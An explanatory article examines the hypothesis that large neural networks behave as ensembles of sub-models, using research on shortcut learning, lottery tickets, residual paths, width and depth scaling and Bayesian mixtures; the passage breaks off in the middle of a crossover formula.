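# Neural networks as ensembles of sub-networks: why shortcuts lead early in training and abstract solutions can overtake them

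## The hypothesis and the claims it makes

A neural network can often fit the same training data in more than one way. It may memorize the answers, rely on a surface feature that happens to correlate with them, or carry out a procedure that produces them. One hypothesis about which prevails, and when, treats a large network as a collection of many smaller models whose outputs combine. Under this hypothesis, crude models lead at first, and models that capture the structure of the problem overtake them later, provided the network is large enough and trains for long enough on enough data. Gwern Branwen set out this hypothesis in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay about OpenAI's language model GPT-3.

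### What training does

A network is a function that turns an input, such as a stretch of text, into an output, such as a probability for each possible next word. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers (175 billion of them in GPT-3) that set how strongly each part of the network responds to the parts feeding into it. Training usually starts from random weights. At each step, the training program runs the network on a small batch of examples and scores the outputs with a single number, the loss. For a network that outputs probabilities, the usual loss is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigned to the right answer. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of 1/16 gives a loss of 4 bits. The training loss is the average loss over the training examples.

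Gradient descent then nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Many training runs add weight decay, a penalty that also shrinks each weight by a small fraction at every step. Together they give the update

*w* ← *w* − η*g* − ηλ*w*

where *w* is a weight, *g* the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, η the step size and λ the strength of the decay. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, a weight that does nothing to reduce the loss shrinks by half in about 7,000 steps, so large weights persist only where the gradient keeps rebuilding them. Weight decay therefore holds down the parameter norm, the length of the whole weight vector, √(*w*₁² + *w*₂² + …). Larger weights make it easier to encode information and so to memorise the training examples, as Gwern puts it in the later essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024).

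Nothing in the update refers to how the network arrives at its answers.

### Why a low loss leaves the rule open

Suppose a network trains on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. It could reach zero training loss by storing each question with its answer in a table. It could also do so by adding column by column, as taught in school, which takes 200 facts (ten digits against ten digits, with or without a carry) and an instruction to move left and repeat. Only the column method also works for 4,127 + 386, which isn't in the table. The table is a memorising solution because it holds the answers to the training examples and implies nothing reliable about others. The column method is an abstract solution, a rule that captures the structure producing the answers and so also works on new inputs.

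Networks can also fall between these two extremes. Some small networks fit their training sums early but start to get new sums right only much later, in a jump known as grokking. Even before the jump, they may do more than look up memorized answers. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (2023) suggests that they can use the fact that order does not matter in addition, so a stored answer for 3 + 5 also works for 5 + 3. On division, where order does matter, accuracy on unseen cases stayed near zero until the jump.

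Testing the network on sums held back from training would reveal whether it had only memorized a table of answers. This test measures in-distribution accuracy, because the held-back examples come from the same source as the training examples, so it can miss a solution that fails on other data. A shallow solution is a rule that uses surface features of the input ("shallow" here doesn't refer to the number of layers in the network). A shortcut is a shallow solution that works on the training distribution but fails when the surface feature no longer predicts the answer.

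In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon at the top left or bottom right. The network could separate the two classes by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around, because it had learned position. Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on examples built to differ from the training data in a chosen way. The choice matters because varying the size of the shapes would have exposed a pixel-counting rule but not a position rule.

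When two rules fit the training data equally well, details of the training run can also determine which one a network learns. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small Transformers (the architecture behind most language models) to accept or reject strings of parentheses. The strings to accept had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, properly nested, while the strings to reject had unequal numbers and bad nesting. A counting rule and a nesting rule therefore both fitted the data, and all 270 networks reached at least 99% in-distribution accuracy. The researchers then tested them on 1,000 strings with equal counts but bad nesting, of which the shortest possible example is ")(". One cluster of networks accepted nearly all of these, as a counting rule would, and another mostly rejected them. A small third group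 classified them by the first symbol alone, a rule too simple to explain those networks' accuracy on ordinary strings. Li and colleagues suspect that this rule was left over from early training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs.

Applied systems have the same problem. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues (2020) found that a single training procedure can produce many predictors that score equally well on held-out data but behave very differently in deployment. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes an unsettled dispute about how language models add. Some researchers find structured, algorithm-like procedures inside the models, while others find a "bag of heuristics", or narrow pattern-matching rules. The latter point to models that handled ordinary sums well but did poorly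 with unfamiliar symbols or gave different answers to A + B and B + A.

### Gwern's argument

GPT-3 could often learn a task, such as unscrambling anagrams, from a few worked examples in its input, with no change to its weights. This is called in-context learning, though Gwern calls it meta-learning. In Gwern's view, the much smaller GPT-2 had shown nothing comparable. In a passage on the "blessings of scale", Gwern asks why larger networks with more data should gain abilities like this when they could simply memorise more.

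Gwern proposes that a big network encodes a vast number of small sub-models, or rules for getting from input to output, so one of them is likely to solve the problem well. The sub-models act as an ensemble, which means their outputs are averaged. Countless sub-models overfit, or fit accidents of the training examples, but these "all average out". According to Gwern, this leaves a preference for simple solutions, a kind of Occam's razor, while still allowing more complex ones as the data require.

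A contrary observation is that "neural nets are lazy", a figure of speech for the way gradient descent follows whatever lowers the loss from the current weights. Sub-models that memorise pieces of the data or use superficial features are the quickest to learn and the easiest to represent. If the model is too small, or there is too little data or computation, training ends with a sub-model that has a low loss but misses important parts of the task.

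With enough data, a general algorithm takes less space than a memorized table. Gwern's example is arithmetic. A network can probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space that the addition algorithm would occupy, so for a modest number of sums the table is smaller. On that estimate, the space would hold the 10,000 sums of numbers below 100 but not the million sums of numbers below 1,000. The table grows with every new sum, while the algorithm stays the same size. GPT-3's training text contains more arithmetic, stated or implied, than any table inside the model could hold, and a sub-model that stored it all would become "extremely large and penalized". At some point, perhaps abruptly, the simplest sub-model that predicts the data accurately is addition itself. Gwern applies the same reasoning to learning new tasks. When the text contains enough slightly different tasks, a general method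 for picking up tasks takes less space than a separate solution for each, and in-context learning results.

The same preference for simplicity thus favours the table when there are few sums and the algorithm when there are many. Gwern does not say what penalises large sub-models. Candidates include weight decay and the averaging itself. If weight decay is responsible, turning it off should stop the algorithm from overtaking the table.

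Gwern offered this as a conjecture, introduced with "I would suggest", and the essay contains no experiment that tests it. It draws on four bodies of research: the compression of large networks into small ones, the lottery-ticket hypothesis (that large networks contain small sub-networks capable of training well alone), Bayesian neural networks, which average predictions over many plausible settings of the weights, and work on circuits. The essay also describes how a language model's prediction error falls as it learns first letter frequencies and eventually reasoning, which is the same order from shallow to abstract. A year later, in the newsletter *May 2021 News* (2021), Gwern stated the idea in part of one sentence and again called it a speculation. In that version the averaging is over lottery-ticket sub-networks, which is a more definite proposal than the 2020 essay's sub-models in an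 "abstract space".

### Five claims

The argument bundles together at least five claims, and some could be true while others are false.

1. A trained network contains many sub-models.
2. Their outputs combine as in an ensemble, and the combination favours simple solutions.
3. Training finds shallow and memorising sub-models first.
4. Abstract sub-models overtake them when the data are rich enough.
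5. Larger models and larger datasets make this more likely.

Whether a network contains many sub-models depends on what "contains" means. A sub-model is a rule, and it need not occupy its own part of the network. A sub-network is a physical subset of the parts (weights, neurons, attention heads or layers) that still computes an output when the rest is removed or held fixed. A circuit is the internal mechanism by which the network carries out one particular computation. Researchers look for sub-networks by pruning, which means removing parts to find a set that suffices. To see what a part contributes, they remove or disable it, which is called ablation. *A Tale of Two Circuits* gives a clear example of sub-networks. In five training runs on a task that depends on the parity of three input bits (whether the number of 1s is even or odd), the network ended up with a sparse sub-network of six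 or eight neurons, sizes that match two known ways of computing three-bit parity. A separate, dense sub-network had been active earlier in training.

Ablation results can mislead, though. Li and colleagues forced every attention head in their networks to spread its attention evenly, which erased the patterns that tracked nesting. In-distribution accuracy fell by only 0.6% on average, but out-of-distribution accuracy changed substantially. It dropped in networks with one type of nesting-related head and rose in networks with another. Both types were more common in networks that followed the nesting rule, so a part can be associated with a rule without helping to carry it out.

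The ensemble claim depends on the sub-models making different mistakes. If *n* predictors have independent errors of typical size *e*, the error of their average is about *e*/√*n*. Averaging does not reduce an error they all share, and a shortcut that most sub-models use is a shared error. Simplicity is also less fixed than the phrase "Occam's razor" implies. In the parentheses experiment, weight decay pushed one-layer and three-layer networks towards counting and two-layer networks towards nesting.

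The arithmetic example supports the overtaking claim for memorising solutions, but its support is much weaker for shortcuts. A table of sums has to grow with each new sum, whereas a million more pictures with the same layout would leave the position rule for stars and moons as simple and accurate as before. Only pictures that break the pattern would raise the rule's loss. This also limits the claim about scale. Geirhos and colleagues warned in 2020 that opportunities for shortcuts do not disappear when a dataset grows by orders of magnitude, because large collections keep systematic biases, such as cows that nearly always stand on grass. Gwern does ask for data that are varied as well as big, and for overtaking shortcuts the variety matters more than the size.

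### Three meanings of "early"

"Early" can mean after few training steps on a fixed dataset, after few distinct examples, or in a small model, which then stands in for an early stage of a large one. Gwern moves between these meanings. For example, the essay says GPT-2 lacked in-context learning because it was too small or shallow, or perhaps because it had not trained long enough on enough data. Evidence about one meaning does not necessarily apply to another.

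The number of training steps can differ from the number of distinct examples seen, because training often passes over the same data many times. *The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi, 2020) compared image classifiers that reused 50,000 synthetic images for 100 passes with classifiers that saw 5 million images once each. Both groups trained for the same number of steps. Their error on new images stayed close until the first group had nearly fitted its training set, after which more steps helped only the classifiers with fresh data. So in that setting the two meanings roughly coincide for most of training. But this comparison was of overall error, and two networks with equal error may still use different rules.

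On other tasks, the distinction determines which solution comes first. In *The two clocks and the innovation window*, Wang, Finn and Liu (2026) trained image generators on tiny pictures of 36 binary cells, divided into groups that each had to satisfy an even-parity rule. With groups of three, the generators began to obey the rule after roughly 10,000 steps, whether the training set held 1,024 pictures or 65,536. The step at which they began to reproduce whole training pictures grew almost in proportion to the size of the set. It was about 95,000 for 1,024 pictures and 460,000 for 4,096, according to the fitted formula 35 × *N*^1.14, where *N* is the number of pictures. The generators therefore learned the rule well before they memorised pictures, the reverse of Gwern's order. With groups of six, they learned the rule from 4,096 or more pictures, but with 1,024 or 2,048 they memorised first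 and did not learn it. Larger networks reached both points sooner, so size alone did not favour the rule. Following the rule also involved some memorising, since most of the new pictures recombined small groups of cells that the network had already seen.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports a similar reversal in networks that learn from examples in their input. When trained on a small or moderate number of different tasks, these networks first use a general method because it is simpler, and later switch to one that memorises the training tasks because it fits those tasks better.

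A small model may also be a poor proxy for an early stage of a large one because it may be unable to learn the abstract solution at all. If so, the shortcuts it uses at the end of training don't indicate the order in which a larger network learns. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, no single-layer network learned the nesting rule, while many with two or three layers did.

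## Sub-networks inside a trained network, and whether their outputs average

A trained network trivially contains many sub-models in the sense that any subset of its parts is a candidate sub-network, and a single layer of 1,000 neurons has about 10³⁰¹ subsets. The claim is informative only if some of these subsets compute useful answers on their own and the full network relies on them. The ensemble claim also requires their outputs to combine as an average does.

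### Dropout

Dropout, a training method that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced in 2012, produces useful sub-networks on purpose. Each training step switches off a random selection of neurons, often half, and updates only the "thinned" network that remains. This discourages co-adaptation, in which a neuron is useful only in combination with particular others. A network with *n* neurons that can be switched off has 2ⁿ thinned versions, which all share one set of weights. After training, the whole network runs, with each neuron's output multiplied by the fraction of training steps in which it was active.

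For a single linear layer, that one run gives exactly the average over all the thinned networks. The layer computes *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …, and if each term survives with probability *p*, the average over all the ways of dropping terms is *p*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …). In a network with nonlinear steps between its layers, the run only approximates the average. Dropout can still reasonably be called an ensemble method, and *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) describes it as averaging over exponentially many networks.

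The thinned networks are far from independent, though. Two random halves of a layer share, on average, half their neurons, so their mistakes will tend to be similar. Dropout also shows only that training can produce a network of this kind, whereas Gwern's claim is about large networks in general, including those trained without dropout.

### Lottery tickets and what pruning can prove

Useful sub-networks also appear in networks whose training wasn't designed to create them. In 2019 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin trained a large network, pruned most of its weights, reset the remaining weights to their original random values and retrained only those. The small network matched the large one's test performance and trained faster, according to the summary in *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need* (Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata, 2020). The sub-network does as well only if it starts from those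 original values. Frankle and Carbin called such a sub-network a winning ticket and conjectured that every successfully trained network contains one. *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race* (Pinson, 2026) reports that other researchers have since found winning tickets in many kinds of network, including language models.

These experiments show that a small part of a large network can be enough for the task, but they give little support to the idea of an ensemble. Each one yields a single sub-network that performs the whole task after being trained separately. None of them shows several tickets working at the same time in the full network. Gwern's 2021 version of the hypothesis needs many tickets working at once, because it averages over them.

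Ramanujan and colleagues observed in 2019 that a large enough network with random weights contains, before any training, a sub-network about as accurate as the trained large network. Malach and colleagues proved a version of this in 2020, and Orseau and colleagues, whose paper Gwern cites, tightened the bound on how large the random network must be. They showed that, given a target network *F* and a larger network *G* with random weights, with high probability some of *G*'s weights can be set to zero so that its output differs from *F*'s by at most a chosen amount ε on every input of interest.

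The proof imitates the target one weight at a time. Let σ(*x*) be max(0, *x*), the function that many networks apply at each neuron. Since *x* = σ(*x*) − σ(−*x*), two neurons of *G* can together multiply an input by *w*, with one neuron handling positive inputs and the other negative ones. Malach and colleagues drew random neurons until a suitable pair appeared. This takes on the order of 1/ε² draws to match a weight to within ε, because a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights must both land in a narrow range. Orseau and colleagues instead assemble *w* from something like its binary digits, keeping neurons worth roughly 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on as needed. The number of neurons then grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. To match a weight to one part in a thousand, 1/ε² is a million, whereas ten binary digits are enough. (Both figures leave out constant factors.)

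Because this theorem holds for any target of a given size, a random *G* can be pruned into a network that adds, one that checks parity, or one that gets every sum wrong. *G* has not been trained and computes none of these. A sub-network found by pruning may therefore do something the full network never did, which is a problem for anyone who uses pruning as evidence about the full network. Choosing which weights to keep is a form of training, and the pattern of zeros can encode the solution. Orseau and colleagues raise nearly the converse idea when they ask whether pruning could be gradient descent's most important task.

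Researchers can avoid the problem in two ways. They can ablate a candidate sub-network and check that the behaviour disappears, although the result is harder to interpret when rival sub-networks share attention heads. They can also choose a sub-network's parts at random, without searching for a set that works and without retraining. The experiments on residual layers and wide layers described below used random selection.

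### Neurons in a race

The name "lottery ticket" suggests that the outcome is settled when the random weights are drawn. Pinson studied how training comes to favour some neurons over others, in networks with one hidden layer that sort inputs into two classes. Early in training, each neuron's incoming weights turn towards a direction that is useful for part of the task. Let δ be the angle that remains between the two, and let *a* be the length of the neuron's incoming weight vector times the length of its outgoing one. While the network's errors are still large, *a* grows roughly as

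*a*(*t*) ∝ e^(*k t* cos δ)

where *k* depends on the step size and the strength of the training signal. Small differences in angle therefore become large differences in size. When *kt* reaches 10, a neuron with cos δ = 0.9 has grown about 55 times as much as one with cos δ = 0.5.

In what Pinson calls a race, the largest neurons with a given target direction reduce the error that was driving growth, so growth slows for every neuron with that direction. The others stay close to their initial size, and pruning can remove them.

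The random start still matters a good deal. In a network of 250 neurons that learned to separate 200 small pictures of aeroplanes and cats from cars and birds, the angles before training predicted to a large degree which neurons would end up largest, and the angles at step 500, before the loss had dropped, predicted it very well. After training from very small initial weights, Pinson could merge near-identical neurons until 150 were left, raising the loss by only 0.1%. With initial weights of a more usual size, Pinson could not merge neurons without affecting the loss. The exponential pattern was fainter with 2,000 pictures, which fits Pinson's argument that a harder task divides the neurons among more races and leaves fewer idle.

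This account doesn't fit the ensemble claim well. Members of an ordinary ensemble train separately, each on the full error. In Pinson's networks, every neuron trains on the error the others leave, so the few that succeed prevent the rest from developing, which is closer to selection than to averaging. But these are single neurons in a very small network, and whole sub-models might behave differently.

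### How much error an average can remove

Suppose that *m* predictors each have an error with variance *s*², and that the errors of any two have correlation *r*. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are *m* variances, each *s*², and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances, each *rs*². An average divides the sum by *m*, which divides its variance by *m*²:

[*m s*² + *m*(*m* − 1) *r s*²] / *m*² = *r s*² + (1 − *r*) *s*² / *m*

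With *s*² = 1 and *r* = 0.3, a single predictor has a variance of 1, an average of ten has 0.37, and an average of a hundred has about 0.307. Adding more predictors never brings the variance below 0.3, because averaging shrinks only the part of the error that differs between them. With *r* = 0, the whole variance falls as 1/*m*, matching the earlier rule for independent errors.

The formula covers only variance, which measures how far errors spread around their mean, and that mean need not be zero. If every predictor has the same mean error *b*, their average does too, which adds *b*² to its expected squared error however many members the ensemble has. Adding members therefore will not remove errors that tend to occur together or an error that every member makes.

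### Paths through residual networks

Residual networks are the architecture for which researchers have pressed the comparison with ensembles furthest. In an older design, each layer receives only the output of the layer before. In a residual network, each block adds its result to its input and passes on the sum. Two blocks, *f*₁ and *f*₂, turn an input *y*₀ into

*y*₂ = *y*₀ + *f*₁(*y*₀) + *f*₂(*y*₀ + *f*₁(*y*₀))

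Information can skip both blocks, pass through either one, or pass through both, which makes four paths. A network with *n* blocks has 2ⁿ.

Veit and colleagues removed blocks from trained image classifiers to see whether the paths depended on one another. Their main network had 110 layers in 54 blocks. They trained it without any dropout-like method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Deleting any single layer from a 15-layer network of the older design (VGG) reduced its accuracy to chance, but deleting a single block from the residual network made no noticeable difference, except at the few blocks that shrink the image, where the effect was modest. The error rose smoothly when they deleted more blocks, and also when they shuffled the order of the blocks. They took this as a sign of ensemble-like behaviour, since the accuracy of an ensemble also changes smoothly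 with the number of its members.

Deleting ten of the 54 blocks raised the error to around 20%. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) reports an error of 6.37% for an intact 110-layer network of the same type. The deletion leaves 2⁴⁴ of the 2⁵⁴ paths, or about one in a thousand. If the paths were equal members of an ensemble, this loss would be undetectable, because the variance term (1 − *r*)*s*²/*m* is practically zero for either number of paths. Either the effective number of members is far smaller than the number of paths, or the deleted blocks contributed something that the others could not replace.

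In the equation for two blocks, the second block acts on the sum *y*₀ + *f*₁(*y*₀). Because that block is not linear, its output does not split into one part for each path, so the paths are not separate predictors. Veit and colleagues accept that residual networks are "not strict ensembles".

They also found that most of the gradient during training comes from short paths, only 10 to 34 layers deep. More than 95% of the paths pass through between 19 and 35 of the 54 blocks, but the gradient shrinks roughly exponentially with the number of blocks it passes through. Littwin and Wolf (2016), in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, added that the ensemble at first consists mostly of paths less than half the network's depth and becomes deeper as training goes on.

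"Shallow" in this literature means "with few layers", so this is not Gwern's order from shallow to abstract. Depth limits which rules a path can compute but doesn't determine which of them it will use, so a path of thirty layers could still compute a shortcut such as the position rule for stars and moons.

*Multi-Residual Networks* tested networks with fewer layers but several residual functions side by side in each block, keeping the number of weights at 1.7 million. On CIFAR-10, a 14-layer network with ten functions per block had an error of 6.42%, almost the same as a 110-layer network of the same size. An 8-layer network with 23 functions per block did worse, at 7.37%. So most of the 110 layers didn't have to run in sequence, though some did. The comparison doesn't show that the parallel functions worked by averaging, since they could also have divided the task between them.

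### Wide networks as averages

A wider network has more neurons in each layer, and averaging over more neurons could explain why it does better. This idea has been most successful at explaining double descent. As a network grows, its error on new examples falls, rises to a peak at about the size where the network can just fit its whole training set, and then falls again. The second fall is surprising because a network beyond the peak has more capacity than it needs, so we might expect it to memorise chance patterns in the data.

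Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, traced the second fall in error to random variation between networks. They trained networks of many sizes to tell odd from even handwritten digits, using 10,000 images and 20 random starts for each size. Beyond the peak, the error of single networks fell steadily with size, but the error was nearly flat when the researchers averaged the outputs of all 20 networks of each size. Large networks did better than medium-sized ones mainly because their outputs depended less on their random starts.

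Their theory predicts that these fluctuations shrink as *N*^(−1/4), where *N* is the number of weights, and that the extra error they cause shrinks as the square of that, *N*^(−1/2). Sixteen times as many weights should halve the fluctuations and cut the extra error to a quarter, and the measurements roughly agreed. At the peak, the size of the network's outputs appears to diverge, and the differences between runs become too large for averaging to help much. In this theory, the error peaks because the variance between runs grows, then falls as that variance shrinks.

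On CIFAR-10, single networks a little beyond the peak, with 40 to 64 channels per layer, classified about 67% to 72% of new images correctly. Averaging 20 such networks raised this to about 80.5% to 80.7%. The best single networks reached only about 77.5%, although they had 1,280 channels per layer and were at least 20 times as wide as the networks being averaged.

If a wide network behaves like an average of several narrower ones, we might be able to find the narrower ones inside it. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) looked for them in the last hidden layer of image classifiers. They kept a random group of neurons in that layer, set the rest to zero and measured accuracy without retraining. Above a certain size, a random group did about as well as a whole network whose last layer had that many neurons. The threshold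 was about 50 of 512 neurons for handwritten digits, 100 of 512 for CIFAR-10 and 200 of 1,024 for its hundred-class version, CIFAR-100. By that measure, the layers held between five and ten separate groups of that size.

Each group above the threshold still classified almost all the training images correctly. The researchers could also reconstruct the whole layer's activity from a single group with a linear formula, and the errors looked like independent noise. They call such groups clones. Extra neurons had duplicated existing features instead of fitting new accidental patterns in the data, and the network's output in effect averaged over the copies.

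This is the most direct evidence that a single network contains an ensemble, but clones appeared only with weight decay and only after the network had fitted its training set completely. In one CIFAR-10 run, the differences between groups became steadily more noise-like until epoch 160 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when the full network reached zero training error. The larger groups reached zero about 20 epochs later. No clones appeared on ImageNet, a much larger and harder collection of photographs, even with 8,192 neurons in the last layer. That network still misclassified about 8% of its training images. Large language models do not reach zero training error on their text, so these results give little reason to expect clones in them.

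The clones are also less varied than the sub-models in Gwern's essay, because they all read from the same earlier layers and carry the same information. If those layers have extracted only the position of a shape, every clone will use position.

How fast the extra error falls as a layer widens is also unresolved. Doimo and colleagues found that it falls as one over the square root of the layer's width. Geiger and colleagues' formula implies one over the width, since the number of weights grows with the square of the width. Doimo and colleagues suggest that weight decay, which the earlier experiments did not use, might account for the difference.

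Both sets of experiments trained on the same images many times. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, mostly used fresh data, which is closer to how language models train, and reached a different conclusion about width. They compared single networks with ensembles of networks trained from different random starts, on image classification and text prediction. This let them split a narrow network's disadvantage relative to a very wide one into variance, which disappears when many narrow networks are averaged, and bias from the narrower width, which remains.

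For narrow networks, the bias was much larger than the variance. A single wide network beat a large ensemble of narrow ones, and the gap was greater on harder tasks. Averaging can't explain this part of the benefit of width, because the ensemble already averages the narrow networks' outputs.

Vyas and colleagues suggest a cause, using a simplified model in which the error divides into components that each shrink at their own rate. The loss at time *t* is the sum of terms *c*ₖ² e^(−2λₖ*t*), where λₖ is the speed at which the network learns component *k* and *c*ₖ² is that component's share of the task. The speeds hardly changed with width, but narrower networks had more of the task in slow components. Suppose a fast component has λ = 1 and a slow one has λ = 0.1. At *t* = 5 the fast one is almost gone, while 37% of the slow one remains. A network with 10% of the task in the slow component would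 have 3.7% of its loss left, and one with 20% would have 7.4%. Averaging many networks like the second does not move any of the task into the fast component.

The exception in these experiments came when half the training labels were wrong and the networks saw the same images repeatedly. The variance was then much larger, and some ensembles of narrow networks beat ensembles of wider ones. Averaging helped most in this case, as expected if errors from fitting noise differ from one random start to the next.

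With clean, fresh data, sufficiently wide networks made nearly the same predictions on individual test examples. A width of about 128 was enough on a simple image task, about 512 on ImageNet, and about 4,000 on a collection of Wikipedia text. Averaging networks that agree this closely cancels little error, because any remaining mistakes are likely to be ones they all make.

### Deep networks as averages

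In language models, the main argument for averaging concerns depth. A Transformer is a residual network, so each layer adds an update to a running vector for every token (a word or piece of a word). In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) considered three ways a model might use additional layers. The layers could build levels of abstraction, each based on the one before. They could divide a smooth path into smaller steps. Or they could make similar, noisy attempts at the same transformation, with errors that partly cancel.

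The researchers first measured how much each layer changed the direction of the running vector in Pythia-410m, a small open language model. If the layers built up abstractions, easy tokens should stop changing early. Only 0.4% of tokens did, and the ones the researchers checked were the first tokens of documents. For the other 99.6%, the middle layers all made updates of similar size. In deeper models of the same family, each middle layer made a smaller update, with a size roughly inversely proportional to depth. Updates from neighbouring layers also pointed in largely unrelated directions, which counts against the idea that the vector follows a smooth path through the layers.

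They then fitted a formula to the losses of about 200 language models from the Chinchilla project, a 2022 study of how loss depends on model size and data:

loss = *A*/width^α + *B*/depth^β + *C*/data^γ + *L*₀

The exponent for depth, β, was 1.2 ± 0.3, which is consistent with the value of 1 expected from averaging. If each of ℓ layers contributes an independent error of size 1/ℓ, the errors add up to about 1/√ℓ. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so this part of the loss scales as 1/ℓ, and doubling the number of layers would halve it.

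Small-scale experiments helped distinguish averaging from the smooth path. The researchers trained networks of 6 to 48 layers to imitate a fixed 128-layer network. When every layer of the fixed network had the same weights, which created a smooth path, the exponent approached 3 by the end of training. When its layers had independent random weights, the exponent stayed close to 1, and the imitating networks' updates resembled those in the language models.

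The argument that language models average rests on their resemblance to small networks that do. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rigorously exclude other mechanisms that would produce the same pattern. Not everything in a language model fits this explanation, either. The first and last layers make much larger changes than the middle ones. When the researchers traced how Pythia-12b completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", they found an earlier group of layers that retrieves facts about the Space Needle and a later group that extracts the city. They suggest that averaging happens within such groups. If so, an abstract procedure with several steps would depend on how the groups connect, and extra layers would mostly make each step less noisy.

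In *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling from Nonlinearity in Attention*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) investigated why layers would behave alike. They trained a simplified Transformer to find the two input items most similar to a query and average their labels. With standard attention, which can concentrate on a few items, each layer learned to focus on the relevant ones. As depth increased, the loss fell towards a floor, with the remaining gap inversely proportional to depth. With linear attention, which cannot exclude irrelevant items, the loss stopped improving after one or two layers, at a much higher level.

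In this model the final output is exactly the average of the predictions made by the *L* layers, so the loss obeys an exact equation:

loss = *C* + (*A* − *C*)/*L*

Here *A* is the average squared error of a single layer's prediction, and *C* is the average product of the errors of two different layers, which measures the error they share. This is the variance formula with *A* in place of *s*² and *C* in place of *rs*², except that *C* also includes any bias the layers share. As the model got deeper, both *C* and *A* − *C* settled at constant values, so adding layers averaged out the errors that differed between layers and left the error they shared.

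That shared error arose because the task requires a weight of exactly one half on each of two items and zero on the rest, and the smooth function that sets attention weights does not consistently produce these weights. Every layer had this limitation, so adding layers did not help. A different kind of attention changed the error floor because it changed what each layer could compute.

The study's main weakness as evidence about language models is that its simplifications make the network an ensemble by design. Each layer reads the same unchanging context, and the output is defined as an average. When Peng and colleagues relaxed these simplifications, they saw similar signs of one-over-depth scaling, but they had no clear theory for those cases, and they say the mechanism may not operate in full language models.

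### Fitted noise and shared shortcuts

Gwern's claim that overfitting sub-models average out is plausible for those that memorise, and a small calculation shows how this could favour an abstract solution. Suppose 100 sub-models contribute equally to the answer to a new sum, where +1 is right and −1 is wrong. Ten of them add correctly and output +1. The other 90 have memorised the training sums and output +1 or −1 at random. The adders contribute 0.1 to the average, and the memorisers contribute noise with a typical size of about 0.095, which is nearly as large. With 10,000 sub-models in the same proportions, the adders still contribute 0.1, but the noise shrinks to about 0.0095, so the larger ensemble nearly always gets the sum right.

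Suppose instead that the 90 share a shortcut that gives the wrong answer, so they all output −1. The average is then 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and it is still −0.8 with 10,000 sub-models in the same proportions. Adding sub-models reduced the memorisers' effect on the average only because their errors were unrelated.

Shortcuts are not always shared so widely. In the parentheses experiment, some networks learned counting and others learned nesting, so an average over them would include some disagreement. The average would follow the rule used by more networks, or by networks with stronger outputs, and nesting would get no extra weight for being the better rule.

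For the average in the shortcut example to become positive, the adders' share of the total weight has to rise from a tenth to more than half. Averaging with fixed, equal weights cannot cause that rise. Either the sub-models have to change during training, or something has to shift weight between them, such as the preference for simplicity that Gwern attributes to the ensemble.

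## How a weighted mixture shifts from shallow to abstract solutions

A Bayesian mixture is a weighted mixture in which each sub-model loses weight when it predicts badly. In the example of 100 sub-models, it would shift weight from the ninety that share a wrong shortcut to the ten that can add. It can also start with a preference for simple rules. Gwern's argument depends on such a preference, which a plain average lacks.

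### From equal weights to changing ones

A plain average over *m* sub-models gives each a weight of 1/*m*, whether its rule takes 50 bits to write down or 2,000. In the standard Bayesian alternative, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work in 1964, a rule starts with a weight of 2^(−*K*), where *K* is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Each extra bit halves the starting weight.

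An average that counts everything equally can still favour simple rules. Suppose a computer fills its memory with 3,000 random bits and runs whatever program they begin with. A particular 50-bit program comes first in a fraction 2^(−50) of all such strings, and a particular 2,000-bit program in a fraction 2^(−2,000). Averaging over all the strings equally therefore gives each short program far more weight than each long one. If simple rules recur among a network's sub-models in the same way, Gwern's averaging would favour them, but averaging alone does not ensure that they recur this way.

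The weights then change with the evidence. For each new example, every sub-model assigns a probability *p* to the answer that turns out to be right, and the mixture multiplies that sub-model's weight by *p*. Since the loss is −log₂ *p*, this is the same as multiplying by 2^(−loss). After *n* examples with an average loss of *L* bits, the weight is proportional to

2^(−*K*) × 2^(−*nL*) = 2^(−(*K* + *nL*))

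The mixture's prediction is the average of the sub-models' predictions, using these weights rescaled to add up to 1. The sub-model with the smallest *K* + *nL* dominates. That sum is the number of bits needed to write down the rule and then use it to record the data.

Suppose the 100 sub-models in the example start with equal weights, and the adders give the right answer a probability of 0.9 while the shortcut sub-models give it 0.1. Each new sum then multiplies the ratio of the adders' total weight to the shortcut sub-models' total weight by nine. The ratio starts at 1 to 9, reaches 1 to 1 after one sum, and 9 to 1 after two.

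### The crossover

Let an abstract sub-model have length *K*ₐ and loss *L*ₐ, and a shallow one have length *K*ₛ and loss *L*ₛ. The abstract one leads once *K*ₐ + *nL*ₐ is smaller than *K*ₛ + *nL*ₛ, which happens after

*n* = (*K*ₐ − *K*ₛ) / (*L*ₛ − *L*ₐ)

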